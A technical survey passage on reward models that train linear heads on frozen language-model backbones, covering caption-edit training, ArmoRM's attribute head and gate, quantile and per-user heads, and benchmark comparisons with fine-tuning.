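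The idea extends a text-only method by Fan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers. Their 2026 paper, *Scaling reward modeling without human supervision*, trains a reward model to prefer the true continuation of a piece of web text to the continuations of other texts in the same batch. The closest equivalent for images, fine-tuning a 2B model to prefer an image's own caption to other images' captions, failed. The model reached 99% on that task but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 56.3% of an untrained baseline. Recognizing whether a caption is on topic doesn't help much in choosing between two responses that both are.

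With edited captions, the head on the 32B backbone scored at least as high as GPT-4o on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Linear head on frozen 32B backbone | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 59.9% | 59.7% |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these scores don't place the head near current frontier models. Only the VL-RewardBench lead is larger than the sampling error, and it depends on the mix of questions in the benchmark. About 60% of the pairs test for hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. The head scored 81.0% on those pairs, 66.3% on reasoning, and 47.5% on general questions, where it did no better than guessing. The training edits mostly create small factual errors about images, and the head does best on the pairs that resemble them.

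The frozen backbone also holds information that the head doesn't extract. When the researchers asked the same 32B model to judge the responses in words, it scored 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, 4.7 points above the linear head. That method takes more computation, because the model has to write out a judgment for both orders of each pair.

### How the training pairs set the head's direction

Because training a linear head is a convex problem, the study can describe exactly what the best head looks like. With a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ and hidden-state differences $d$ between preferred and rejected responses, the best head satisfies (leaving out a scaling constant)

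$$\lambda w^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-w^* \cdot d)\, d\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-w^* \cdot d)$ is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong outcome. The best head points along a weighted average of the difference vectors, with more weight on pairs where this probability is higher. If a developer changes the mix of pairs, the head's direction changes.

Suppose one feature records whether a caption gets colours right and another whether it gets counts right. In 90% of training pairs the responses differ by $(1,0)$, a colour error, and in the other 10% they differ by $(0,1)$, a counting error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best head is $w = (1.56, 0.40)$. If the proportions are reversed, the best head is $(0.40, 1.56)$.

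Both heads score 100% on a benchmark in which each pair contains a single error. But when one caption gets only the colours right and the other gets only the counts right, the first head always scores the caption with the correct colours higher, and the second head always scores the caption with the correct counts higher.

The study produced the same effect with real data. The researchers ranked the edits by how much each one lowered the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. They trained one 2B head on the 15,000 edits that lowered the score most and another on 15,000 that barely lowered it. The two heads scored about the same on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench (60.3% and 59.7%). On VL-RewardBench, the first head did better than the second on the hallucination pairs (78.4% and 72.0%) and worse on the reasoning pairs (56.8% and 63.4%).

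With 749 hallucination pairs, a gap that size is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions, though each head comes from a single training run. Its cause is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of pairs the edit comes later than that, so many of the edits it missed were simply too late in the caption for it to read. The two heads may differ because of where the errors appeared rather than what kind they were.

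A head can also learn an unintended preference, such as one for response length. After training on the same pairs, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7% in the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench. The 2B head tended to score shorter responses higher, while the 8B head tended to score them lower. Most of the edits left the caption's length unchanged, but the loss also compares captions of different images, which differ in length. The researchers excluded the category when comparing heads.

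A head trained to prefer human captions to captions written by a language model did even worse, scoring 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. This is well below chance, apparently because the head had learned to recognize human writing and the benchmark's responses all come from models.

Other training choices mattered much less. Changing the loss, using four times as many pairs, or training for twice as long moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

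### When unfreezing the backbone helps

The researchers also trained a frozen and an unfrozen 2B model on the same 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated public dataset with AI-generated preference labels. In the unfrozen model, they trained every weight except those of the image encoder. The last column leaves out benchmark questions that also appear in RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Trained part | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, without overlap |
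|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated pairs | Linear head | 55.1% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Curated pairs | Head and backbone | 63.7% | 68.6% | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Edited captions, one word changed | Linear head | 82.0% | 67.3% | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| Edited captions, mixed edits | Linear head | 92% | 68.2% | 58.4% | not reported |

On the curated pairs, unfreezing the backbone added 10.9 points overall and 6.9 points on the five categories, to reach 61.3% there. Part of the overall gain may come from the safety and bias category, where a model's score depends on whether it favors longer or shorter responses.

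The frozen head needed no such help on edited captions. Fine-tuning the backbone on these captions matched the frozen head on Multimodal RewardBench only for the 8B and 32B models. The fine-tuned 32B model did worse than the frozen head on VL-RewardBench, although that run stopped early. In an earlier series of runs, a fully fine-tuned 2B model scored 58.2% after training on mixed edits, about 10 points below the frozen head in the table. The two runs differ in other ways, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

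Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind suggests why the two datasets behave so differently. The linear head on the frozen backbone recognized 82% to 92% of the edits, so the hidden states must encode them in a nearly linear form, which left little for fine-tuning to improve. On the curated pairs it reached only 55.1%, barely above chance. The head could not read most of the information that determined those labels, but fine-tuning could make some of it readable.

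Too few labels could explain part of the curated result, because the head had about seven noisy labels per weight (15,000 pairs for 2,048 weights). But extra labels barely improved Yang and colleagues' frozen model, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

These results fit the theoretical prediction that freezing the backbone lowers accuracy when people's choices depend on things that the pretrained features don't express linearly. Ordinary preference data resemble the curated pairs more than the edited captions, because the two responses usually differ in many ways at once. Before full fine-tuning, a developer can check for this problem by training a linear head and testing it on held-out pairs from the same source. Accuracy close to 50% suggests that unfreezing may be worth the compute.

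The frozen head trained on one-word edits scored 3.9 points lower on the five categories than the model fine-tuned on curated pairs, but 2.0 points higher on VL-RewardBench. The edited captions were also 2.4 times as long as the curated responses, so they gave the heads more text to train on.

### Benchmark rank and best-of-n selection

The researchers then used the heads for best-of-n selection. They sampled 16 responses to each of 2,500 prompts that asked for image captions or answers to questions about images, and kept the response each head scored highest. They measured the share of selected captions that mentioned an object missing from the image.

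The head with the higher benchmark score didn't reliably choose better responses. On 500 hard questions answered by an 8B model, the 2B head chose a correct response 77.6% of the time and the 8B head 74.0%, even though the 8B head scores higher on the benchmarks. When a 2B model wrote the answers, the 8B head did better, with 76.2% to the 2B head's 74.2%. Choosing the response to which the 2B backbone gave the highest probability, which required no training, did about as well as the trained heads.

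On captions, the 8B head did slightly worse than taking the model's single most likely caption. In one set, 37.6% of the captions it chose mentioned an object missing from the image, compared with 34.6% of the most likely captions. A perfect selector would have reached 6.6%.

A follow-up test helps explain this. The researchers paired a real caption with a copy containing one planted error, and the heads ranked the original higher at least 93% of the time. But the score difference was small compared with the spread of scores among the 16 real captions. A head can therefore detect a planted error and still be unable to tell which of several different captions is most accurate.

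Retraining the head on the caption model's own mistakes worked better. An automatic checker labeled the 16 candidates, which gave 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. The retrained 2B head lowered the share of captions with missing objects by 5.1 points compared with the single most likely caption, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The same checker supplied many of the training labels and the final measurement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

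The benchmark ranking is a poor guide for choosing among a few similar heads on related backbones, even though benchmark scores correlated well with best-of-n results across Malik and colleagues' far more varied reward models.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif used their probes to reduce the number of human labels that preference training needs. They trained a probe on 500 labeled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained a language model on the resulting data. Fitting the probe took less than a minute on one GPU.

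They compared the probe with a LoRA classifier trained on the same 500 pairs, using Qwen 3 0.6B for both:

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |
| LoRA classifier | 56.5% | 57.2% | 85.5% |

The probe's lead on UltraFeedback fits the theory that frozen features do better when labels are scarce. But on Nectar, LoRA beat the probe by 10 points. Five hundred labels can be enough to fine-tune a model when the signal is strong, so the number of labels alone doesn't determine which method is better.

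They then trained language models on the probe's labels with DPO and used a larger language model as judge. On Anthropic-HH, these models beat models trained directly on the 500 human-labeled pairs in four of five cases. Direct training caught up once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, and it did clearly better with all 50,000.

The probe's results with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, look much better but are hard to trust. IPO models trained on the probe's labels often matched or beat models trained on all 50,000 original labels. But on UltraFeedback and Nectar, they lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons, so the wins over the original labels probably reflect a problem with the IPO training and not the quality of the probe's labels.

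### Backbones that have already seen preference data

Preference training can also change what a probe can read. Sinha and colleagues applied six alignment methods to their three chat models and probed them again. KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read linearly. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in the Llama and Qwen models, and PPO and SimPO had little effect. ORPO also cut the Llama model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, so the probe may have done worse on that model simply because the training damaged the model overall.

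It may also matter whose preferences the backbone's training reflected. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained Llama model, the average hidden states of chosen and rejected responses were clearly separated, but most of that gap disappeared after the developer's alignment training. If the pattern holds more widely, a pretrained backbone without alignment training could be a better starting point for a frozen reward model that serves people whose views differ from those in the alignment data.

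*Probing Preference Representations* introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that freezes a finished reward model and trains a separate linear classifier on its final hidden state for each of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version, which has two labels per quality, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6%, and a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%. In the harder version, which has three labels, they averaged 67.0% and 62.0%. The paper describes its baselines as also trained on preference data, so the gap doesn't measure what preference training adds to a plain language model.

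The averages probably overstate what the classifiers can read from the frozen models. Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion weights all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easier version, most likely because 90.9% of the test responses have the same label and the classifiers always chose it. Training also lasted only about 100 steps, with a learning rate of at most 0.00005. With a standard optimizer such as AdamW, no classifier weight could have moved by more than about 0.006.

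Benchmark scores tracked results in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and five amounts of data, and optimized the same language model against each with PPO. The correlation between probe accuracy and the final model's win rate was above 0.8 for every quality. Larger training sets could have improved both, so the correlation doesn't show that probe accuracy would identify the better of two reward models trained on the same amount of data.

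The hidden states also helped identify rewards that PPO should ignore. The researchers grouped the hidden states of labeled responses into clusters, and during PPO they discarded any response that lay far from every cluster. The resulting model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. The win rates come from a single training seed.

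## Heads added to a reward model that is already trained

The best-known reward models with frozen backbones use backbones already fine-tuned on preference data. Their results therefore show how much training only a head can improve or redirect an already trained reward model, but not how well a head works on a plain language model.

### ArmoRM step by step

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), a reward model designed so that people can inspect its scores. A developer can't tell from a single number whether an answer scored well because it was helpful or because it was long, so ArmoRM first predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combines them into one score.

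The backbone comes from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 reward model that several of the same researchers had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They replaced its scalar head with a multi-attribute head and kept the backbone frozen. If $h$ is the hidden state at the last token and $r$ is the list of ratings for a response, the new head $W$ minimizes the squared error

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^\top h - r\big\|^2$$

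Because $h$ is fixed, this is ordinary least squares, which splits into one problem per attribute and has an exact solution. The whole head has 77,824 weights. Wang and colleagues saved the hidden states to disk and solved the regression on a CPU.

Converting ratings to preferences also loses information. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

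Most of the predicted ratings rise with verbosity, so adding them up would reward long answers. ArmoRM corrects each rating by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Wang and colleagues choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose predicted helpfulness rises by 0.6 for each extra point of verbosity, so $\lambda = 0.6$. A response with helpfulness 3.5 and verbosity 4 gets $3.5 - 2.4 = 1.1$. A shorter response with helpfulness 3.2 and verbosity 3 gets $3.2 - 1.8 = 1.4$ and now ranks higher. The correction removes the correlation only on average and on data like the reference set, so a length preference could remain for particular kinds of prompt.

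The last component is a gate, a small nonlinear network that decides how much each attribute counts. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and its 19 outputs are non-negative weights $g_i(x)$ that sum to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

Suppose a refusal is rated 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a full answer is rated 0.3 and 0.8. For a dangerous request, the gate might give safety a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, so the refusal scores 0.83 and the answer 0.35. For a mathematics question, the gate might reverse the weights, so the refusal scores 0.27 and the answer 0.75.

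For any single prompt, ArmoRM is still a linear head, because the gate's weights are the same for both responses. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the gate supplies some combinations of prompt and response that a fixed linear head would need the backbone to compute. But every resulting head is a weighted average of the same 19 corrected directions.

Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the backbone and the attribute head both fixed. They used the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs, with one extra trainable number $\beta$ that multiplies the score difference:

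$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(R_c - R_r)\big)$$

The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6.3 million weights, roughly 80 times as many as the attribute head. Training it on saved hidden states took one GPU.

### How much the new heads added

ArmoRM reuses the backbone of an already trained reward model, so comparing the two models' RewardBench scores shows what the new parts contributed. The overall score gives half weight to the last category, a set of older test data.

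| RewardBench category | Original scalar reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM's 5.4-point gain removes about a third of the errors and comes from hard chat questions, reasoning and safety. ArmoRM also came within 0.3 points of a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

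The comparison holds the backbone constant but not the training data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM's attribute head was trained on 585,400 rated examples and its gate on about 1,004,400 preference examples. The gain could therefore come from the attributes, the gate or the new labels. Fitting a new scalar head to the same preference examples on the same frozen backbone would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues compared only the finished system with the original model.

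An experiment on another task suggests that the new labels matter. *RAGCompass* (2026) trains a model to choose which search system should handle a query. New heads on the frozen backbone of a fully trained version scored between 0.3598 and 0.3599, while training the backbone and head together gave 0.3596 to 0.3623. Changing the head's depth, pooling or loss made little difference. If the same holds for reward models, a new head adds little to a backbone that has already learned from the same labels, and ArmoRM's improvement depended on its extra data.

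### Predicting a range of ratings

People often disagree about a response, but a head trained with least squares predicts only their average rating. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, kept ArmoRM's design but predicted several quantiles of each rating. For example, predicting 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 points, takes 19 linear heads per attribute on the frozen backbone.

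To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, a head's prediction $q$ for a rating $y$ has the loss

$$\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

Suppose three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5. At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting 1 gives a total loss of $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, while predicting 5 gives $2 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 0.8$, so the head learns to predict 5. At $\tau = 0.5$, the best prediction is 1. The raters' disagreement is visible in the gap between the two predictions but not in the average rating, 2.33.

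A gate then combines the attributes, as in ArmoRM. Dorka ranks responses by the mean of the predicted distribution. An average of linear heads is itself a linear head, so this model can't express any ranking that ArmoRM's design couldn't. The only difference is how training finds the weights.

The accuracy gain is correspondingly small. The quantile model averaged 91.2 across the four main RewardBench categories, and ArmoRM averaged 90.8. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the sampling error of either score is at least half a point. The original scalar reward model averaged 84.7 on the same categories. Dorka reports 83.6 for it, but that figure includes the older test sets.

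The predicted distribution is more useful in reinforcement learning, where a developer may want to avoid occasional terrible answers. Dorka trained a policy on the average of $-e^{-cr}$ over the predicted rewards $r$, where $c$ controls the penalty for low rewards. With $c = 2$, a response that everyone rates 0.5 gets $-0.37$, while one that half of people rate 0 and half rate 1 gets $-0.57$, although both have the same average rating. The resulting policy produced fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on the average predicted reward.

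The frozen backbone is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The result would be evidence about plain pretrained features only if that model had no earlier preference training.

### Ratings compared with preference pairs

ArmoRM's use of ratings might explain part of its gain if regression on ratings were better than Bradley-Terry training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested this with matched data. Annotators rated two responses on five attributes and then said which they preferred and by how much. After filtering out pairs with strong disagreement, the researchers had 6,766 training pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in several ways:

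| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry loss, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best version of each method scored about the same, 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for Bradley-Terry. Predicting all five attributes scored slightly lower than predicting helpfulness alone. The number of attributes and the form of the labels therefore probably don't explain much of ArmoRM's 5.4-point gain. However, a frozen 8B model could behave differently from a fine-tuned 70B one.

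Using both ratings and preferences as labels helped a little. The difference in helpfulness ratings between two responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so preferences contain information that ratings don't.

The researchers then moved the model's weights about 1.5 times as far in the direction of the last training stage, which raised the score to 94.1. They tried nearly 30 step sizes, so that gain is less certain. The model ranked first among more than 140 on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

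They also found a problem with the Chat Hard category, where ArmoRM made its largest gain. Some of its correct answers come from people and others from GPT-4. A rival 27-billion-parameter model beat theirs by 11 to 19 points on the subsets labeled by GPT-4, but the two models were within about 2 points of each other on the subsets labeled by people. They suspect the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data. If some of ArmoRM's ratings also came from GPT-4, as is likely, part of its 11.7-point gain may reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

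### Training both heads and the backbone together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that single-score and multi-attribute training help each other when they share a backbone. Their method, SMORM, puts two linear heads on the same hidden state. One gives a single score and is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other predicts attribute ratings and is trained with squared error. Training updates both heads and the backbone to minimize the sum of the two losses.

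This differs from ArmoRM in a way that matters when the backbone is frozen. The two losses then share no trainable weights, so each head learns the same weights it would if trained alone. Training the heads together can help only if the backbone also changes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues give two theoretical results. First, if features are bounded and the two kinds of label are positively correlated, the average attribute score $r_m$ is at least $c\,r_s - \varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the single score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high single score therefore guarantees a reasonable attribute score only if $\varepsilon$ is small, because any two linear functions of the same bounded features satisfy such an inequality when $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Second, joint training gives lower error for both heads when there is enough data. This result assumes that one setting of the backbone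 is optimal for both tasks, so that labels for either task help to find it.

The experiments support the idea better than the theorems do. With a Gemma-2B backbone and 40,000 preference pairs plus ratings from HelpSteer2, SMORM's single-score head reached 71.0 on RewardBench. A model trained on the preference pairs alone scored 64.2, and the best version of GRM, which keeps training the backbone to generate text, scored 69.5. The attribute head gained more, rising on Mistral-7B from 66.0 when trained on the ratings alone to 79.9 with joint training. SMORM learned from more labels than either baseline, so any extra data of similar quality would probably produce some of the improvement.

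An 8-billion-weight version of SMORM matched ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4 in the same comparison, using 20,000 rated examples and 80,000 preference pairs. ArmoRM had used almost 16 times as much data for its heads. This suggests that a trainable backbone needs fewer labels than heads on a frozen one, although training more weights would be expected to take more labels. The comparison is loose because SMORM started from a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its data may have been of higher quality.

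SMORM also did better when Zhang, Liu and colleagues optimized against it. They trained proxy reward models on one dataset, ran best-of-n and PPO on prompts from another, and measured the results with a gold reward model. With the Gemma backbone, SMORM's gold score rose steadily in both tests, while GRM's fell in best-of-n as selection became stricter. Averaging separately trained scalar and attribute models did worse in best-of-n than the scalar model alone. SMORM's single-score head alone worked about as well as the average of its two heads, which fits the view that training on the ratings improved the shared backbone.

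### How ArmoRM forms its preferences

*reward-lens* compares the internal computations of ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with an ordinary scalar head. The library multiplies the hidden state after every layer by the reward head's weights, which gives a provisional score at each depth. For a preference pair, it records the depth at which the gap between the two responses' provisional scores first reaches half its final size.

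On about 695 RewardBench pairs, Skywork-Reward reached the halfway point at 90% to 93% of the network's depth in every category. ArmoRM reached it at 64% to 78%, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM also used different parts of the network for different qualities. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the ten most important components for two qualities, such as safety and correctness, overlapped by 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM and by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork-Reward.

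The paper takes this as a sign of ArmoRM's multi-objective design, but there are other possible explanations. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses the average of its 19 attribute directions by default. That average leaves out the gate, so the analysis describes a head that ArmoRM doesn't use to rank responses. The difference could also arise because the attribute heads were fitted after the backbone was frozen. Running the library on the same backbone with its original scalar head would help test this.

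The final score gaps were 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM and 4.5 to 9.4 in Skywork-Reward. This difference is mostly a matter of scale. Wang, Xiong and colleagues initialized $\beta$ at 100, and multiplying ArmoRM's gaps by 100 gives 2 to 10.

The depth figures also don't show which layers cause a preference. Components that seemed important by projection often had little effect on the score when their outputs were replaced one at a time. The rank correlation between the projection and replacement measures averaged $-0.03$ for ArmoRM and $-0.26$ for Skywork-Reward, based on one pair for each of three qualities. In the library's bias tests, ArmoRM appeared to reward confident wording and heavy formatting while Skywork-Reward appeared to penalize them, but each result comes from only two pairs of examples.

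### Heads for individual users

A single score averages over people who want different things. Because a head has few weights compared with a backbone, a developer could store a separate head for every user. *LoRe* (2025) reduces the cost further by building each user's head from a few shared directions. If $e(x,y)$ is the frozen embedding of a prompt and response, user $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big(e(x,y)\cdot V_k\big)$$

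The matrix $V$ holds $K$ directions that all users share, and $w_u$ holds user $u$'s $K$ weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. With a hidden width of 4,096 and $K = 8$, $V$ has 32,768 weights, and each new user adds 8.

Suppose one direction measures detail and another measures warmth. Response A scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, and response B scores 0 on detail and 1.5 on warmth. A user with weights $(0.8, 0.2)$ gives A 1.6 and B 0.3, while a user with weights $(0.2, 0.8)$ gives A 0.4 and B 1.2. The first user prefers A and the second prefers B, although both use the same two directions.

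*LoRe* reports better accuracy than earlier methods on both familiar and new users, but an error in its released code casts doubt on those results. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and a head could identify the preferred response by the punctuation. When they formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same level as the reward model that supplied the embeddings. They write that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published figures. Kirin's withdrawn result also came from a small head on frozen features that reached implausibly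 high accuracy by exploiting a flaw in data preparation.

Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), which splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

The frozen backbone was Skywork-Reward. The weights can be negative, so the model can represent one user disliking what another likes. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one head for the whole population, which makes the effect of personalization easy to measure.

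RBD was fitted to 200 users from Community Alignment, a multi-country dataset that records who gave each label. The typical user had labeled 225 pairs. Skywork-Reward's original head was right on 64.0% of held-out pairs, RBD on about 67.0%, and the corrected LoRe on about 60.8%. LoRe had memorized its training data, reaching 99.5% accuracy on it. RBD's penalties on weight size kept its training accuracy down to 72.5%.

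RBD's gain came from the shared head, since removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 users not seen in training, fitting a personal part to 5 labeled pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and more labels only raised it back to the accuracy of the shared head.

The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong enough. On artificial users with known, conflicting tastes, accuracy was 52% with one shared head and 91% with a separate head for each user. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposing preferences in the embeddings of PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The differences between real users may be too small or too inconsistent for the method to detect.

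The backbone may also be part of the problem. Its developers trained it to predict one score for everyone, an objective that doesn't reward keeping features on which people disagree. Consistent with this, Galatolo and Beloucif found that alignment training removed most of the separation between chosen and rejected PRISM responses. Eldagla and colleagues tested only Skywork-Reward, so a plain pretrained backbone might support better personal heads.

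The shared head's results show that the backbone holds useful information that its original head doesn't extract. In a separate fit, the shared head reached 63.3% on PRISM, compared with 59.0% for the original head, and 70.5% on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6%. The two heads pointed in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity between 0.01 and 0.05), yet their scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75. Different weights can produce similar rankings when many entries of the hidden state vary together.

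Newer work on personal heads still uses preference-trained backbones. *PerSPL* (2026) compares its own heads with LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling, another per-user method, on saved hidden states from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. Because all three methods use the same features, the comparison of heads is fair, but it does not show how they compare with fine-tuning. Two other baselines run on their original GPT-2 and OPT-350M backbones, so any lead over them could come from the stronger backbone. PerSPL also includes a Bradley-Terry head on the same hidden states. Given RBD's results, such a shared head is the most important baseline for any per-user method to beat.

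### Adapting Skywork-Reward-V2 with a head or with LoRA

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of language models fine-tuned on a large, carefully filtered collection of preference data. It is a useful reference point for what full fine-tuning can achieve at 8 billion weights. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests it alongside ArmoRM on two sets of human preferences, one from LM-Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, and the other from the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

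They also adapted the model to LM-Arena data, either by training a new head on the frozen backbone or by updating the backbone with LoRA. PPE was not used in training, so it serves as an out-of-distribution test.

| Reward model | LM-Arena | PPE, average of six categories | PPE, all pairs without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, as released | 54.6% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, as released | 60.4% | 60.2% | 67.6% |
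| Skywork-Reward-V2, adapted with LoRA | 66.3% | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, frozen, new head | 66.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| CSPF, three frozen reward models | 68.0% | 61.7% | 69.2% |

Before any adaptation, Skywork-Reward-V2 beat ArmoRM by about 5 points on the six-category average and by 8.5 points on pairs without ties. The gap shows that ArmoRM's strong position on RewardBench in 2024 doesn't carry over to these tests. It doesn't measure the effect of freezing, because Skywork-Reward-V2 came out a year later and was trained on different data.

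Training only a head raised accuracy on LM-Arena by 6.4 points, compared with 5.8 for LoRA. On PPE, the frozen version improved by 0.9 points and the LoRA version lost 0.5. This pattern fits the feature-distortion theory, but the evidence is weak. The LoRA result comes from one random seed, while the frozen result is an average over six. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained the LoRA version for only one pass and reported a single learning rate, so a better-tuned run might do as well as the frozen version.

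The new head took two inputs, the hidden state and the reward model's original score. The original score gives the head a good starting point on any data, which may help explain why it held up on PPE.

CSPF combines the hidden states of three frozen reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. It encodes each hidden state twice, once in a space that all three models share and once in a space specific to that model. Extra loss terms push the shared codes to agree and the specific ones to remain distinct. The trainable part has 17.5 million weights, about as many as the LoRA version's 15.3 million. The single frozen model with a new head achieved most of CSPF's 7.6-point gain on LM-Arena. Adding reward models beyond the third lowered accuracy.

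Averaging the three models' final scores did worse than using Skywork-Reward-V2 alone (56.5% on LM-Arena) because the two weaker models lowered the average's accuracy. Their hidden states were still useful, which supports RBD's finding that a reward model's features contain more information than its score uses.

Taking features from a layer before the last also helped in networks that had already been trained as reward models. Using the last token's hidden state, CSPF reached 68.3% on LM-Arena with features from about 63% of the way up each network and 67.4% with features from the top. On PPE, the best depth was 75%, which gave 61.0%, compared with 60.0% at the top.

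### The comparison that would isolate pretrained features

Retraining a head is an effective way to adapt a good reward model to new data. It raised Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy on LM-Arena as much as LoRA did and raised Skywork-Reward's accuracy on Community Alignment by about 3 points. The gain probably depends on how much the new labels differ from those used to train the backbone.

None of these results shows how much of the accuracy was available before preference training. Testing this for ArmoRM would require fitting the same attribute head and gate to the hidden states of the original Llama 3 8B language model, with the same ratings and pairs. If that version scored near 89 on RewardBench, most of ArmoRM's accuracy would come from pretraining. Yang and colleagues' frozen language model fell well short of its LoRA version, which gives some reason to expect a lower score, but that model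 was a quarter of the size of Llama 3 8B and its head was trained without attribute ratings.

ArmoRM's regression ran on a CPU, but only after an earlier training run had fine-tuned all or part of an 8-billion-parameter network on preference data. A developer who can download a suitable reward model avoids the cost of that run. If no existing reward model covers the developer's language or subject, the developer would have to pay for the run or use plain pretrained features.

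## Reward models that start from random weights

A researcher can test how much pretraining contributes to a reward model's accuracy by resetting the backbone's weights to random values and training on the same preference pairs. Any accuracy the model still reaches must come from the labels, the head or the transformer architecture. Comparing a frozen backbone with a fine-tuned one can't show pretraining's contribution, because both are pretrained.

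### Four versions of the same reward model

A full design crosses two choices, whether the backbone starts from pretrained or random weights and whether training updates it.

| | Backbone frozen | Backbone trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained weights** | The head uses features that pretraining built | Preference labels adjust the pretrained features |
| **Random weights** | The head uses whatever an untrained network passes on | Preference labels have to build the features from nothing |

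The frozen pretrained and frozen random versions have the same architecture, head and labels, so the gap between them measures what pretraining adds to the features a head can use. The gap between the fully trained versions measures how much the pretrained start still matters when training can change every weight. Comparing the two random versions shows how much a backbone can learn from preference labels alone.

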